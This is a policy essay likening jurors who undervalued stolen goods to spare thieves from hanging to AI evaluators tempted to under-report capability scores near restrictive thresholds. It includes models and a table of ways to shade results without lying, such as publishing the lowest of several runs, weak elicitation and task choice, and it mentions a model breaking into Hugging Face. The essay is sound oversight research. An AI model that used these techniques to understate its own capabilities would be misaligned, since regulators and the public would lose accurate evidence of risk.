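When Parliament sets a penalty that most people find too harsh for the offence, victims, witnesses, jurors, judges and the Crown each have a chance to keep the offender from the gallows, and they often take it. Some offenders therefore escape punishment altogether, and other thieves notice. The same victims and jurors might have accepted a milder penalty. In 1813, according to Hansard, Romilly complained that offenders who deserved some punishment received none, and he asked for a penalty that was mild but certain. In an 1810 pamphlet, he had imagined a law under which a thief would always have to return the goods and spend a few weeks, or even a few days, in prison.

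His most telling example came from a law that the Crown did enforce. Fraudulent bankruptcy was a capital offence, and the Crown had shown mercy only once. Yet he said in 1818 that there had been just four capital convictions in 85 years, although such frauds happened every year. Creditors let the fraud go because the only alternative was "the shedding of blood", as Hansard reports it. A member named Smith described a similar problem with forgery. London's bankers, he said, had formed a joint committee to prosecute forgers so that no single banker's pity could get in the way, but even this had failed. When the Crown stopped pardoning people, victims seem to have shown mercy earlier by not prosecuting, which was harder to see. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to skip a test that could trigger an automatic penalty.

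"Impunity" describes these cases better than it describes the verdicts at 39 shillings. A thief whom the jury spared usually still went to prison or to the colonies, because he could be convicted of a lesser offence. A rule with a single threshold has no such fallback, so if 50 points trigger a ban and an evaluator reports 49, the model may go on sale with no extra safeguards. A small misstatement of the score could therefore do more harm than a jury's large misstatement of the goods' value.

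In 1811 Frankland, who opposed repeal, fairly summarized the reformers' view that the law was, in Hansard's words, "nominally too severe, practically not severe enough". He thought their reasoning was muddled because it assumed that thieves would see how often mercy was granted and conclude that nobody would hang, while victims would see the same facts and fear that everybody would. But both reactions can be reasonable, because a thief may accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of hanging that a victim may refuse to have on their conscience.

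Frankland's better objection was that Parliament had already tried a milder law. Early in Queen Anne's reign, it changed the rules on benefit of clergy so that larceny was no longer capital. By 1713 it was complaining, in the preamble to the dwelling-house act, that servants and others felt encouraged to rob houses. The preamble is weak evidence about crime rates because Parliament was using it to justify the new act. More importantly, Frankland was attacking the last step of Romilly's argument, that harsh laws increase crime. The comparison with AI evaluators needs only the earlier step, that people who have to trigger a harsh penalty look for ways to avoid doing so.

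### When the penalty changes the finding

Economists used to model law enforcement as if a government could set the size of a fine and the chance of imposing it independently. On that assumption, it can make sense for the government to look for offenders rarely and fine everyone it catches the maximum. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that the two are linked wherever courts must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, because the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Suppose courts convict half of all offenders when the fine is £100, so an offender expects to lose £50. If a £1,000 fine makes courts so cautious that they convict only 4 percent, the expected loss falls to £40. Andreoni concluded that imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime and that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

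The distortion can occur without anyone lying, simply because a court wants stronger proof before it does something drastic. An evaluator could likewise ask for one more round of tests before declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and sincerely consider this rigorous.

The best testimony that something similar happens in AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As people generally understood the old policy, reaching its thresholds for help with weapons or for automated AI research would have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, possibly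 for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he doesn't think Anthropic actually made any unreasonable calls.

His account of a lower threshold makes a useful comparison. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on a set of protections called ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. As Romilly's argument predicts, the company was willing to act on an ambiguous finding when the consequence was manageable, but its staff felt pressure to avoid a finding when they thought the consequence would not be.

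Karnofsky had campaigned for about a year to drop the old commitments, so his account is also a defense of what he did. He describes pressure but does not report that it altered a result. Still, he watched the process from inside and was admitting something awkward about his own employer. His reasons also resemble the jurors' more closely than an explanation based on greed would suggest. He saw little public benefit in a pause by Anthropic alone, much as jurors saw little in hanging a shoplifter.

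Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, found a second distortion in the old policy. An escape clause let Anthropic relax its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They argue that using the clause would have given the company a reason to claim that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. Such a clause can thus shift the pressure to understate from capability measurements to risk estimates.

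### A simple model of under-reporting

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sees a lot of room for game-theoretic models of AI evaluation, and suggests borrowing from the economics of monitoring and testing. Even a very simple model is useful here. Let *s* be the model's true score and *T* the threshold. Reaching the threshold costs the measurer *K*. Lowering the report costs *c* for each point, which covers the work of producing a misleading result, the discomfort of doing so and the harm of planning around a wrong number. There is also a probability *p* of being caught and a punishment *F*, so the expected punishment is *pF*. A measurer who cares only about these costs will under-report when:

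*K* > *c*(*s* − *T*) + *pF*

Suppose the threshold is 50, with *K* = 10, *c* = 2 and *pF* = 4, in millions of dollars. If the true score is 52, reporting a score below the threshold costs 2 × 2 + 4 = 8, which is less than 10, so the measurer under-reports. At 54 it would cost 12, so the measurer reports honestly. The break-even point is 53. The measurer therefore reports true scores from 50 up to 53 as just below 50, which produces bunching.

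Doubling the consequence alone to 20 moves the break-even point to 58. A legislature that doubled the severity of its restriction for safety would fail to detect AI models well over the threshold as well as borderline ones. The break-even model also explains why juries undervalued goods so brazenly. No court could punish them, undervaluing goods by another pound had almost no downside for them, and a life was at stake, so nothing stopped them from valuing £50 in cash at 39 shillings.

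If the consequence grows by *g* for each point above the threshold instead of arriving all at once, lowering the report by one point reduces the consequence by *g* but adds a burden of *c*. When *g* is less than *c*, under-reporting always leaves the developer worse off, even with no punishment. With *g* = 1 and *c* = 2, a developer whose model scores 60 faces the same total consequence as before, 10, but each point it under-reported would reduce that consequence by 1 and add a burden of 2.

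If the slope is steep, the problem returns at higher scores. With *g* = 3, a measurer gains 3 and loses 2 for each point of understatement, and the net gain of 1 per point has to exceed the expected punishment of 4. Measurers whose models score up to 54 then report honestly, while those above 54 report a score at the threshold. The most capable models would be missing from the record. A graded consequence therefore protects honesty only if its slope is gentle compared with what a measurer loses by understating a result.

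The formula leaves a lot out. Some evaluators won't understate a result whatever the incentive, and others would gain from reporting a danger, for instance by attracting attention. Nobody has estimated *K* or *c* for an AI developer, so the numbers illustrate how the variables relate but don't predict how much under-reporting there would be.

### Lowering a score without lying

In practice, *c* and *p* depend on how much latitude the measurement allows. Suppose a model's true score is 52, the threshold is 50, and chance moves each test result up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, a single run falls below 50 about 25.2 percent of the time and stays at or above it the other 74.8 percent. An evaluator who runs the test five times has about a 77 percent chance of getting at least one result below 50:

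1 − 0.748^5 ≈ 0.77

The evaluator can then publish that run. Its score is real and matches the log. The lowest of five runs would average about 48.5, while the average of all five would fall below 50 only about 7 percent of the time. Five runs can therefore make the report more or less accurate, depending on whether the evaluator publishes the average or the lowest score.

Noise of this size is realistic, though on the high side for a well-built test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks, using three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' deliberate randomness set to zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the chance of at least one result below 50 in five runs is about 38 percent, which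 is half the earlier figure but still well above the roughly 9 percent chance in a single run.

Pass marks make noise matter more, because a small change in the score can reverse the finding. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on four tasks, including promoter prediction in genetics and redshift estimation in astronomy. In 42 percent of the combinations it tested, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others. Identical setups also cleared the pass mark on some runs and missed it on others, especially in redshift estimation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Even an honest evaluator with the budget for only one or two runs may be unable to tell which side of a pass mark a model is on.

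Repeating the test is only one of the choices open to an evaluator. Each of these can lower a result, and each has a respectable reason behind it:

| Choice | What would lower the result | A respectable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Testing one that refuses dangerous requests | Most users will get that version |
| Elicitation | Basic prompts, few tools and no extra training | Staff and computing time are scarce |
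| Tasks | Picking ones the model does badly | They look more like a real attack |
| Pass mark | Comparing the model with a strong human expert | Weaker help may add little danger |
| When to stop | Ending the tests after a result below the line | The budget has run out |

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) faced most of these choices in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, where they drafted a sample argument that an AI system is too weak to assist cyberattacks. They warn that commercial pressure to release a system may tempt evaluators to pick tasks it does badly. Setting the pass mark takes just as much judgement. In their example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", so someone has to measure how well each would do with only internet search. An evaluator who recruits unusually good apprentices for that comparison raises the pass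 mark.

Goemans and colleagues also advise ending the most thorough elicitation when the evaluators no longer see spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. This is sensible, but the evaluators themselves decide when returns have diminished, so the template also calls for records of the elicitation and an independent review of them.

Elicitation matters so much that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts of future scores for agents with little work put into their prompts and tools and for agents with a lot. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test setup unless it states the elicitation used. A regulator who receives a score without that information can't tell how much elicitation went into it.

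Four choices from the table that each take a point off the score turn a 53 into a 49. In the model above, this latitude makes shading easier (lower *c*) and punishment less likely (lower *pF*). If *c* falls from 2 to 1 and *pF* falls from 4 to zero, the break-even point moves from 53 to 60. Thresholds stated in words leave even more room, since two careful readers can disagree about the same evidence. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold.

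A more exact measure would remove many of these choices. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw three drawbacks to using loss this way. He also pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company close to a limit could therefore leave its pretraining unchanged and put more effort into the second stage, making its model more capable while still reporting its loss accurately.

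### Silence about hazards in a race

A developer can also withhold what it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious security flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) starts from this episode and asks why a laboratory would publish evidence of danger if doing so might spur on its competitors.

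In the model, a laboratory tests its system and sometimes finds proof of a dangerous capability. It can then say nothing or warn the public, which helps defenders protect themselves. It can't fake the proof, and a warning doesn't directly reveal how advanced the laboratory's research is. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival treats a warning as a hint of progress and may speed up its own work. That hurts an advanced laboratory more, because it has a valuable lead to lose.

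Ding works through an example in which a warning is worth 4 to the laboratory and costs between 0 and 12 to prepare, with every cost equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. The rival gains from speeding up only if the chance that it is facing an advanced laboratory is at least 60 percent. Advanced laboratories make 70 percent of the dangerous findings, so if they published everything, the rival would always speed up. But then so many of them would withhold warnings that the rival would no longer gain from speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after about 61 percent of warnings.

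An advanced laboratory therefore warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 4 − 3 × 0.61, or about 2.2, which happens 18 percent of the time. For a less advanced laboratory the limit is about 3.4, and it warns 28 percent of the time. If preparation costs 3, the less advanced laboratory warns and the advanced one stays silent about the same evidence. Both would warn a third of the time if the rival did not react, so most of the silence in this example comes from the cost of preparing a warning. Fear of pursuit adds 15 percentage points of silence among advanced laboratories and 5 among the others.

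| | Warning worth 4 | Warning worth 7 | Warning worth 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Rival speeds up after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

Increasing a laboratory's reward for a warning from 4 to 7 nearly doubles reporting, but the rival then always speeds up, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Letting laboratories tell defenders in confidence works better in this example, even though a confidential report is worth slightly less to them and does only two-thirds as much to prevent an accident. Ding also proves that if a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a safer world, its voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident, because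 it would not otherwise accept the disadvantages of giving them.

These numbers are illustrations, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's plans. The setting also differs from an automatic threshold, because the laboratories can choose to say nothing, which a rule wouldn't allow, and the harm comes from a competitor's reaction rather than a legal restriction. But an enforced delay would probably also hurt a leader more than a follower, for the same reason. If so, *K* is largest for the developer with the most advanced models, whose scores the public most needs to trust.

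This kind of withholding would be hard to detect from published reports, because every warning in the model is true. Ding suggests comparing the warnings laboratories choose to publish with confidential logs of all their evaluations, which the law would require them to file with an oversight body or an outside evaluator.

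## The view that jurors are a poor guide to AI evaluators

A reader could accept everything Romilly said about juries and still doubt that we can learn much from it about AI companies. Nobody seems to have published a full case against the comparison, but it is not hard to make one. Jurors were private citizens deciding whether a stranger should live, whereas evaluators are mostly employees or contractors deciding whether a product has become dangerous, and they work under different pressures and laws.

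### Pity and profit

Jurors undervalued stolen goods out of mercy, and partly to protect their own consciences. In September 1831 the Duke of Sussex presented a petition to the House of Lords from about 1,100 London householders who had served on juries or were liable to serve. They included the foremen of seven successive Old Bailey grand juries, which decided whether a case should go to trial. According to Hansard, the petitioners wrote that jurors feared becoming "accessory to judicial murder". An evaluator who reports a high score does not send anyone to their death. The report may lose a developer revenue or a contractor its client, but most people would distort the truth more to save a life than to protect sales.

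But jurors also decided whom to spare. In *Albion's Fatal Flaws* (1983), John Langbein examined 177 Old Bailey cases from four sessions between 1754 and 1756. Juries usually avoided the capital charge for thefts from shops and houses, and the exceptions tended to suggest a gang. They never spared a highway robber they had convicted, though the sample has only four robbery cases. Langbein concludes that partial verdicts were really sentencing decisions. Broadly, jurors were lenient with the thieves who seemed least dangerous. Profit would instead push an evaluator to be lenient with the most capable model, because that model would probably earn the most and so lose the most from a delay.

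The commercial motive isn't obviously weaker than the jurors' motive either. Jurors gained nothing by being lenient and may even have lost by it, since they had to own some property and could be victims of theft themselves. The Duke had heard that many of the 1831 petitioners had suffered badly from forgery, yet some had helped the forgers to leave the country. A developer's interests, by contrast, all favour release. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at frontier AI companies probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and adds that many of these companies are running at enormous losses. This argument about incentives doesn't show that anyone has biased a score, but a company that is running out of money may badly need to release its model.

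Profit does attract less sympathy than mercy, and jurors relied on other people's sympathy. In one of Langbein's cases, a woman thought a thief had taken more than eight shillings from her but valued the money at five, because the magistrate John Fielding had told her to "Do it rather under than over." Few outsiders would help a company hide a dangerous model. An evaluator therefore couldn't get away with anything as blatant as the 39-shilling verdicts, and would have to use methods that each look reasonable on their own.

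### Bushell's Case

Jurors also had a legal protection that evaluators lack. In 1670 an Old Bailey jury acquitted William Penn and William Mead, two Quakers arrested for preaching to a crowd in a London street. The judges, who had pressed hard for a conviction, fined each juror 40 marks (about £26) and jailed the jurors until they paid. Edward Bushell refused to pay and applied to the Court of Common Pleas for his release. Chief Justice John Vaughan ruled in his favour.

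Vaughan's opinion, *Case of the Imprisonment of Edward Bushell*, is based on the limits of what a judge can know. He reasoned that a false verdict deserved punishment only if the jurors had known that the evidence was clear and acquitted anyway. But jurors came from the neighbourhood, and might know things about the facts or the witnesses that no one had mentioned in court. Even people who had heard the same testimony could honestly draw opposite conclusions from it, as judges often did from the same legal case. The idea of jurors relying on private knowledge was already out of date by 1670, as Phillips and Thompson (1986) point out in *Jurors v. Judges in Later Stuart England*, but Vaughan's point about honest disagreement still held.

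Judges went on threatening juries after the ruling, and in civil cases they began ordering a new trial when they disliked a verdict. They could not do this in felony trials, which included the theft cases. Lord Mansfield, a leading eighteenth-century judge, conceded that jurors had the power to do wrong and that this was a matter "between God and their own consciences".

AI companies have more than conscience to deter them from understating a model's capabilities. California can fine a developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, investors or victims may sue, and staff can go to the press. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a July 2024 *Washington Post* article in which OpenAI employees said the company had "failed" the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. Twelve jurors who agreed on a verdict didn't have to explain it to anyone, whereas a developer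 that understates a score has to trust everyone who saw the results to keep quiet.

The fines may not deter much. Suppose a company has $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest amount that California's full rules cover, and a tenth of it comes from one model. Delaying that model by a month would cost about $4 million, four times the maximum fine for one violation. The company would save money by paying the fine even if it were certain to be caught. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation could cost far more, though nobody can predict how much.

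California would also run into the difficulty Vaughan described. Its law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the state has to show more than that a conclusion was wrong. Vaughan did leave judges free to punish jurors for neglecting their practical duties, for example by leaving their fellow jurors or accepting evidence outside court. He treated those duties as "ministerial" and the verdict as a judgement. If the same distinction holds for AI, a regulator will find it much easier to penalize an evaluator who skipped a required test than one who interpreted mixed results generously.

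It also matters who the measurer answers to. Before Bushell's Case, according to Phillips and Thompson, Chief Justice Kelyng forced one jury to change its verdict from manslaughter to murder, and the prisoner hanged. Accountability made those jurors' verdict follow the wishes of the judge who could punish them. An evaluator who depends on the developer for a salary or the next contract is accountable in much the same way, but the developer usually wants a low score.

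### Tests after the report

A jury valued the stolen goods once, and nobody checked its valuation afterwards. Users, rivals and researchers keep testing an AI model for as long as it is on sale. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after a system's release. An evaluator who reports 49 for a model that really scores 70 can expect someone to contradict the report, and people will then be less likely to believe the evaluator about the next model.

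The prospect of being contradicted deters a developer less if the contradiction comes slowly. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance each month of demonstrating the hidden ability, the chance that it stays hidden for a year is only 0.8^12, or about 7 percent. But discovery would take five months on average, and the developer could sell the model in the meantime. If the rule would have imposed a 100-day delay, a low report could still benefit the developer even though somebody would almost certainly disprove it eventually, unless the disproof brought a further penalty.

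Later finding that a model was more capable than its score suggested wouldn't prove that the evaluator had deliberately scored it too low, either. People keep finding better prompts and tools, so the evaluator could often truthfully say that these didn't exist at the time of the test. The public also usually gets a version that refuses dangerous requests, and people outside the company can't test models it keeps for its own use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policy generate evidence about such internal deployments too. An unreleased model occasionally reveals the mistake through its own actions, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face, but relying on such incidents would be undesirable.

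Retesting is therefore a much better guard against large understatements than small ones. If the true score is 52 and the reported score is 49, a later score of 52 may differ from the reported one only by chance.

### Honest mistakes

Elizabeth Hobbs's jury could not have mistaken the value of her coins, but AI evaluators are much less certain of a model's capabilities. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that current tests may significantly underestimate those capabilities, so many low scores are probably honest mistakes.

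This objection is damaging because honest mistakes affect the two kinds of judgment differently. A jury that was just bad at valuing lace would have overvalued it about as often as it undervalued it, so consistently low values suggest a motive. But weak elicitation nearly always makes AI scores too low, so published scores would tend to fall short of what models can do even if every evaluator were honest. A critic who took that shortfall as evidence of pious perjury would then be wrong.

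For the same reason, a dishonest evaluator is harder to catch. Imagine that one evaluator in five shades results, that shaded reports come out too low 90 percent of the time, and that honest ones do so 30 percent of the time. The share of low reports that someone shaded is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If honest evaluators made such mistakes only 1 percent of the time, as people might when counting coins, about 96 percent of low reports would be dishonest. A reader who suspected every low report would then almost always be right, but would be wrong more than half the time in the first case, even though the dishonest evaluators behaved the same way in both.

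*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends treating scores as lower bounds and leaving a conservative safety margin. This is a sensible protection against honest mistakes, but it works less well against deliberate understatement, because an evaluator who knows the margin can aim below it. If a regulator lowers the trigger from 50 to 40 to be safe, the evaluator can aim for 39. Frederick Byrne's jury adjusted to a new threshold in much the same way.

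### Other ways to object

A developer that dislikes a threshold can respond honestly by adding the safeguards the rule requires or by arguing in public that the threshold is in the wrong place. If the rule is the developer's own policy, the developer can also rewrite it, as Anthropic has. A juror with a prisoner in front of him had none of these options, so he had a much stronger reason to misstate the facts.

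Jurors did have some lawful ways to resist, though. The 1831 petition followed a similar one that Henry Brougham presented to the House of Commons in November 1830. According to Hansard, Thomas Denman said in the debate that Brougham's petition showed the "painful alternative" jurors faced of either condemning a man to death unjustly or deciding against the evidence.

By 1831 Brougham was Lord Chancellor and had much less patience with these jurors. According to Hansard, he told the Lords that he could not understand how honourable men could trifle with their oaths. He argued that a juror's job was to say whether the prisoner had committed the crime, and that if the punishment was wrong, the guilt lay with the legislature. Lord Tenterden, the Lord Chief Justice, added that few people who committed capital offences were put to death and that judges were anxious to find grounds for mercy.

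A juror could convict, recommend mercy and petition Parliament to change the law. Many undervalued the goods instead, probably because that was certain to save the prisoner, whereas mercy depended on the Crown and reform on Parliament. An honest alternative seems to discourage lying only if the person tempted to lie can rely on it to work.

By that test, a company's leaders have little reason to under-report under a policy they control, since they can change the policy. If a statute imposed the restriction, they would have to persuade legislators, much as the petitioners did. An evaluator on the company's staff is already closer to the juror's position, because an evaluator who thinks the threshold is foolish usually can't rewrite it but has some control over the measurement.

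### Reasons to report a high score

Jurors had nothing to gain by overvaluing a stolen handkerchief, but AI companies may well gain by making their models sound dangerous, because a dangerous model is also impressive. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sums up this practice as "Scare, hype, release". He traces it to 2019, when OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. Several of the people behind that announcement later moved to Anthropic.

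According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, OpenAI's chief executive said Anthropic was using fear to sell Claude Mythos and suggested that the hype was also a way to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select group. Altman runs a direct competitor, and neither he nor Marcus shows that Anthropic inflated a measurement. But the incentive they describe is plausible. Outside evaluators may have the same incentive, since a frightening result gets attention and can make them look independent.

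Whether a developer wants its rivals to know how far ahead it is depends on the size of its lead. Ding notes that if a laboratory's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage competitors, so a warning could bring it an extra benefit. Otherwise the news may spur them on. As an example of how quickly a rival can react, Ding cites OpenAI, which has said that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

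Companies can also benefit from attention more easily when no severe restriction follows. Anthropic chose to limit access to Mythos, and the announcement did not trigger a ban. Under an automatic ban, a company would get the same attention for a model it could no longer sell.

A developer with both incentives might want a score high enough to impress customers but not high enough to trigger the rule. It would be tempted to report 49 whether the model scored 46 or 52. Reported scores would then bunch just below the threshold, and some of them would be exaggerated.

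### When the comparison holds

The prediction is weakest where developers can rewrite a rule or easily satisfy it with safeguards, because they then have much less reason to under-report. Retesting and the risk of exposure weaken it for large understatements of publicly available models, but have little effect on small ones near the threshold. The other differences mainly change the form that under-reporting would take. Jurors protected the least dangerous thieves, while evaluators with a profit motive would protect the most valuable models. Jurors also had to state an obvious falsehood, whereas scientific uncertainty would let an evaluator run a short test or interpret the results generously. If companies also want to look impressive, understated scores would be closer to the threshold. Jurors are therefore the best guide to a case that does not yet exist, in which a statute severely restricts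 a model, the developer cannot change the restriction, outsiders cannot test the model, and its true score is only just over the threshold.

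## The view that the trigger should stay automatic

Someone could accept that a heavy automatic restriction would tempt evaluators to report a score of 49 and still want to keep the restriction. Otherwise, a company or an official would decide what to do after seeing the score, and under competition they may nearly always decide to carry on. Defenders of the theft statutes also preferred to keep a severe law that people often evaded, but they did not want it applied automatically.

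### Frankland's defence of severe laws

In March 1811 Romilly was trying for the second year running to repeal the death penalty in the dwelling-house act, and Frankland spoke at length against him. Cloth printers and bleachers had petitioned the Commons for punishments that were certain instead of severe. Frankland agreed that certainty would be better if anyone could supply it. If an invisible hand struck him whenever he reached out to do wrong, he said, it would not need to strike hard. But human laws depended on victims, witnesses, juries and judges all doing their part, so he argued, according to Hansard, that these laws must "compensate by the severity of their sanctions for the uncertainty of their execution".

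Frankland put the odds at 500 to 1 that nobody would ever detect the thief, 100 to 1 that the evidence would fall short, and 10 to 1 on each of many other events. Even with only one of those other events included, the combined odds give one punishment for about 557,000 thefts. To make stealing 40 shillings a bad bet, the penalty would have to be as bad as losing £1.1 million. Frankland was exaggerating for effect, but his reasoning is also flawed because he treated the odds as fixed, whereas Romilly's complaint was that severe penalties themselves made punishment less likely.

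Frankland also wanted discretion as well as severity. He thought Parliament should set the maximum penalty and leave judges and the Crown to apply it to the offenders who deserved it, and he objected that the reformers' codes left nothing to "wise and good men". He suspected that "might be hanged" frightened people more than "must be hanged", because nobody can measure a vague danger. A man recently back from the convict settlement at Botany Bay had told him about a gang that took legal advice on robbing waggons. The advisers could not agree on whether it mattered that a waggon was moving, or stood in an inn yard or under a shed, so the gang left waggons alone. Where the law was clear, thieves planned their crimes so that they risked transportation at worst, and went ahead.

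That story is a better argument against a fixed threshold than for one. Thieves who knew the value at which the death penalty began could steal goods worth slightly less, and a developer that knows a restriction begins at 50 can stay just below it.

Frankland said he had gone back to the works of the theologian William Paley, whom Romilly had called the ablest defender of the existing system. Under that system, many kinds of offence carried the death penalty, and judges and ministers chose the few offenders who would be executed. According to Hansard, William Windham, an MP who defended Paley in February 1810, argued that no statute could describe every degree of guilt, so somebody had to fit the punishment to the offender. He added that this discretion should only reduce sentences and that known rules should govern it.

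### Romilly on discretion

Romilly had attacked the system in the same 1810 debate, a year before Frankland's speech. He told the Commons about two men accused of stealing poultry together on the Norfolk circuit. Lord Loughborough tried the first and gave him six months in prison because he had a good character and no earlier offence. The other had run away, but he came home and surrendered when he heard about the sentence. His judge, Mr Justice Gould, thought a severe punishment for a first offence would set a better example. He sentenced the man to seven years' transportation, and the voyage began as the first man was leaving prison.

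Judges also disagreed about what made a crime worse. Some punished an offence more heavily because it was rare in the district and they wanted to check it early, and others because it was common and they wanted to stamp it out. Romilly thought that Parliament should pass only laws it meant to enforce, and that if judges kept their discretion, Parliament should at least give them rules for using it.

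Windham replied that discretion had to rest somewhere, and accused Romilly of moving it from judges to juries. Romilly called out "No, no", but Windham had noticed a real difficulty, because jurors who set the value of stolen goods were already deciding who might hang. Similarly, if a law bans every AI model that scores 50 or more, nobody has discretion after the model is scored, but the evaluator who produces the score still has plenty.

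An automatic ban would combine the severe penalties Frankland defended with the certain punishment Romilly wanted, and neither man argued for the two together. Frankland hoped to frighten thieves, who did not sit on their own juries. A developer that tests its own model is both the party being deterred and the party judging the evidence, so a heavier restriction gives it more reason to avoid building a dangerous model and to avoid finding out that it has built one.

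### Deciding before the score arrives

The modern case for an automatic trigger starts from the pressure on whoever would otherwise decide. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. This pressure can keep even people who would prefer to stop from doing so. Suppose two developers each have a model over the threshold. If both pause, each gains 8. If both go on, each gains 5. If only one goes on, it gains 10 and the other gains 2. Each developer does better by going on, whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 8.

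A rule that binds both gets them to 8. They may also find it easier to agree on the rule beforehand, when neither knows whose model will reach the threshold first. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht gives a political reason to prepare early. He expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, and to use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a related argument against leaving the decision to outside auditors. Under the scheme he criticises, a developer must halt development unless it can convince auditors that its model is safe. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" while under great pressure to let the work continue. He expects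 that they would approve dangerous models. He also compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

Westover is making a prediction, and the record so far is mixed. OpenAI chose to report that Astra was Critical when it could have argued otherwise, although it expected to release the model within days. Anthropic committed in advance, in 2023, and dropped the commitment when keeping it looked likely to mean a long pause. So a company that can withdraw its own promise may yield to the same pressure as one that left the decision open. The argument for binding commitments is much stronger for a statute or an agreement that outsiders can enforce.

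Such a commitment could be worth having even if it made the measurements worse. Suppose that under an automatic ban evaluators report only 60 percent of dangerous models as over the threshold, but the ban stops every model they report. If leaders decide case by case instead, evaluators report more honestly and flag 90 percent, but leaders stop only half of those. The ban then stops 60 percent of dangerous models, and case-by-case decisions stop 45 percent. The ban loses its advantage if leaders would act on more than two-thirds of the reports they receive, or if evaluators under the ban would report fewer than 45 percent of dangerous models. Nobody knows the real rates. This calculation also ignores that the ban would stop some harmless models and that defenders would hear about fewer dangerous ones.

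A lighter consequence for crossing a threshold would distort capability measurements less. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, including making existing AI more widely useful. This would keep the commitment in place while leaving the company profitable work to do.

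### Pachocki's common limits

A fixed trigger would also tempt measurers less if it used a number that was hard to shade. Pachocki's candidate, pretraining loss, is the average surprise a model shows at each next piece of a text it has not seen before, so a lower loss means better prediction. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

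Researchers also call this log-perplexity. A loss of 0.7 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that today's methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict huge amounts of text. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to the passage Davidmanheim quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what those abilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. This is a good reason to base the trigger on loss, which an evaluator can measure without first guessing which danger to look for.

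Before crossing a first limit, developers would have to reach a concrete milestone, such as developing a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. The limit would take effect automatically, but someone would have to judge whether the milestone had been reached. Whoever made that judgement would then face much of the pressure to carry on.

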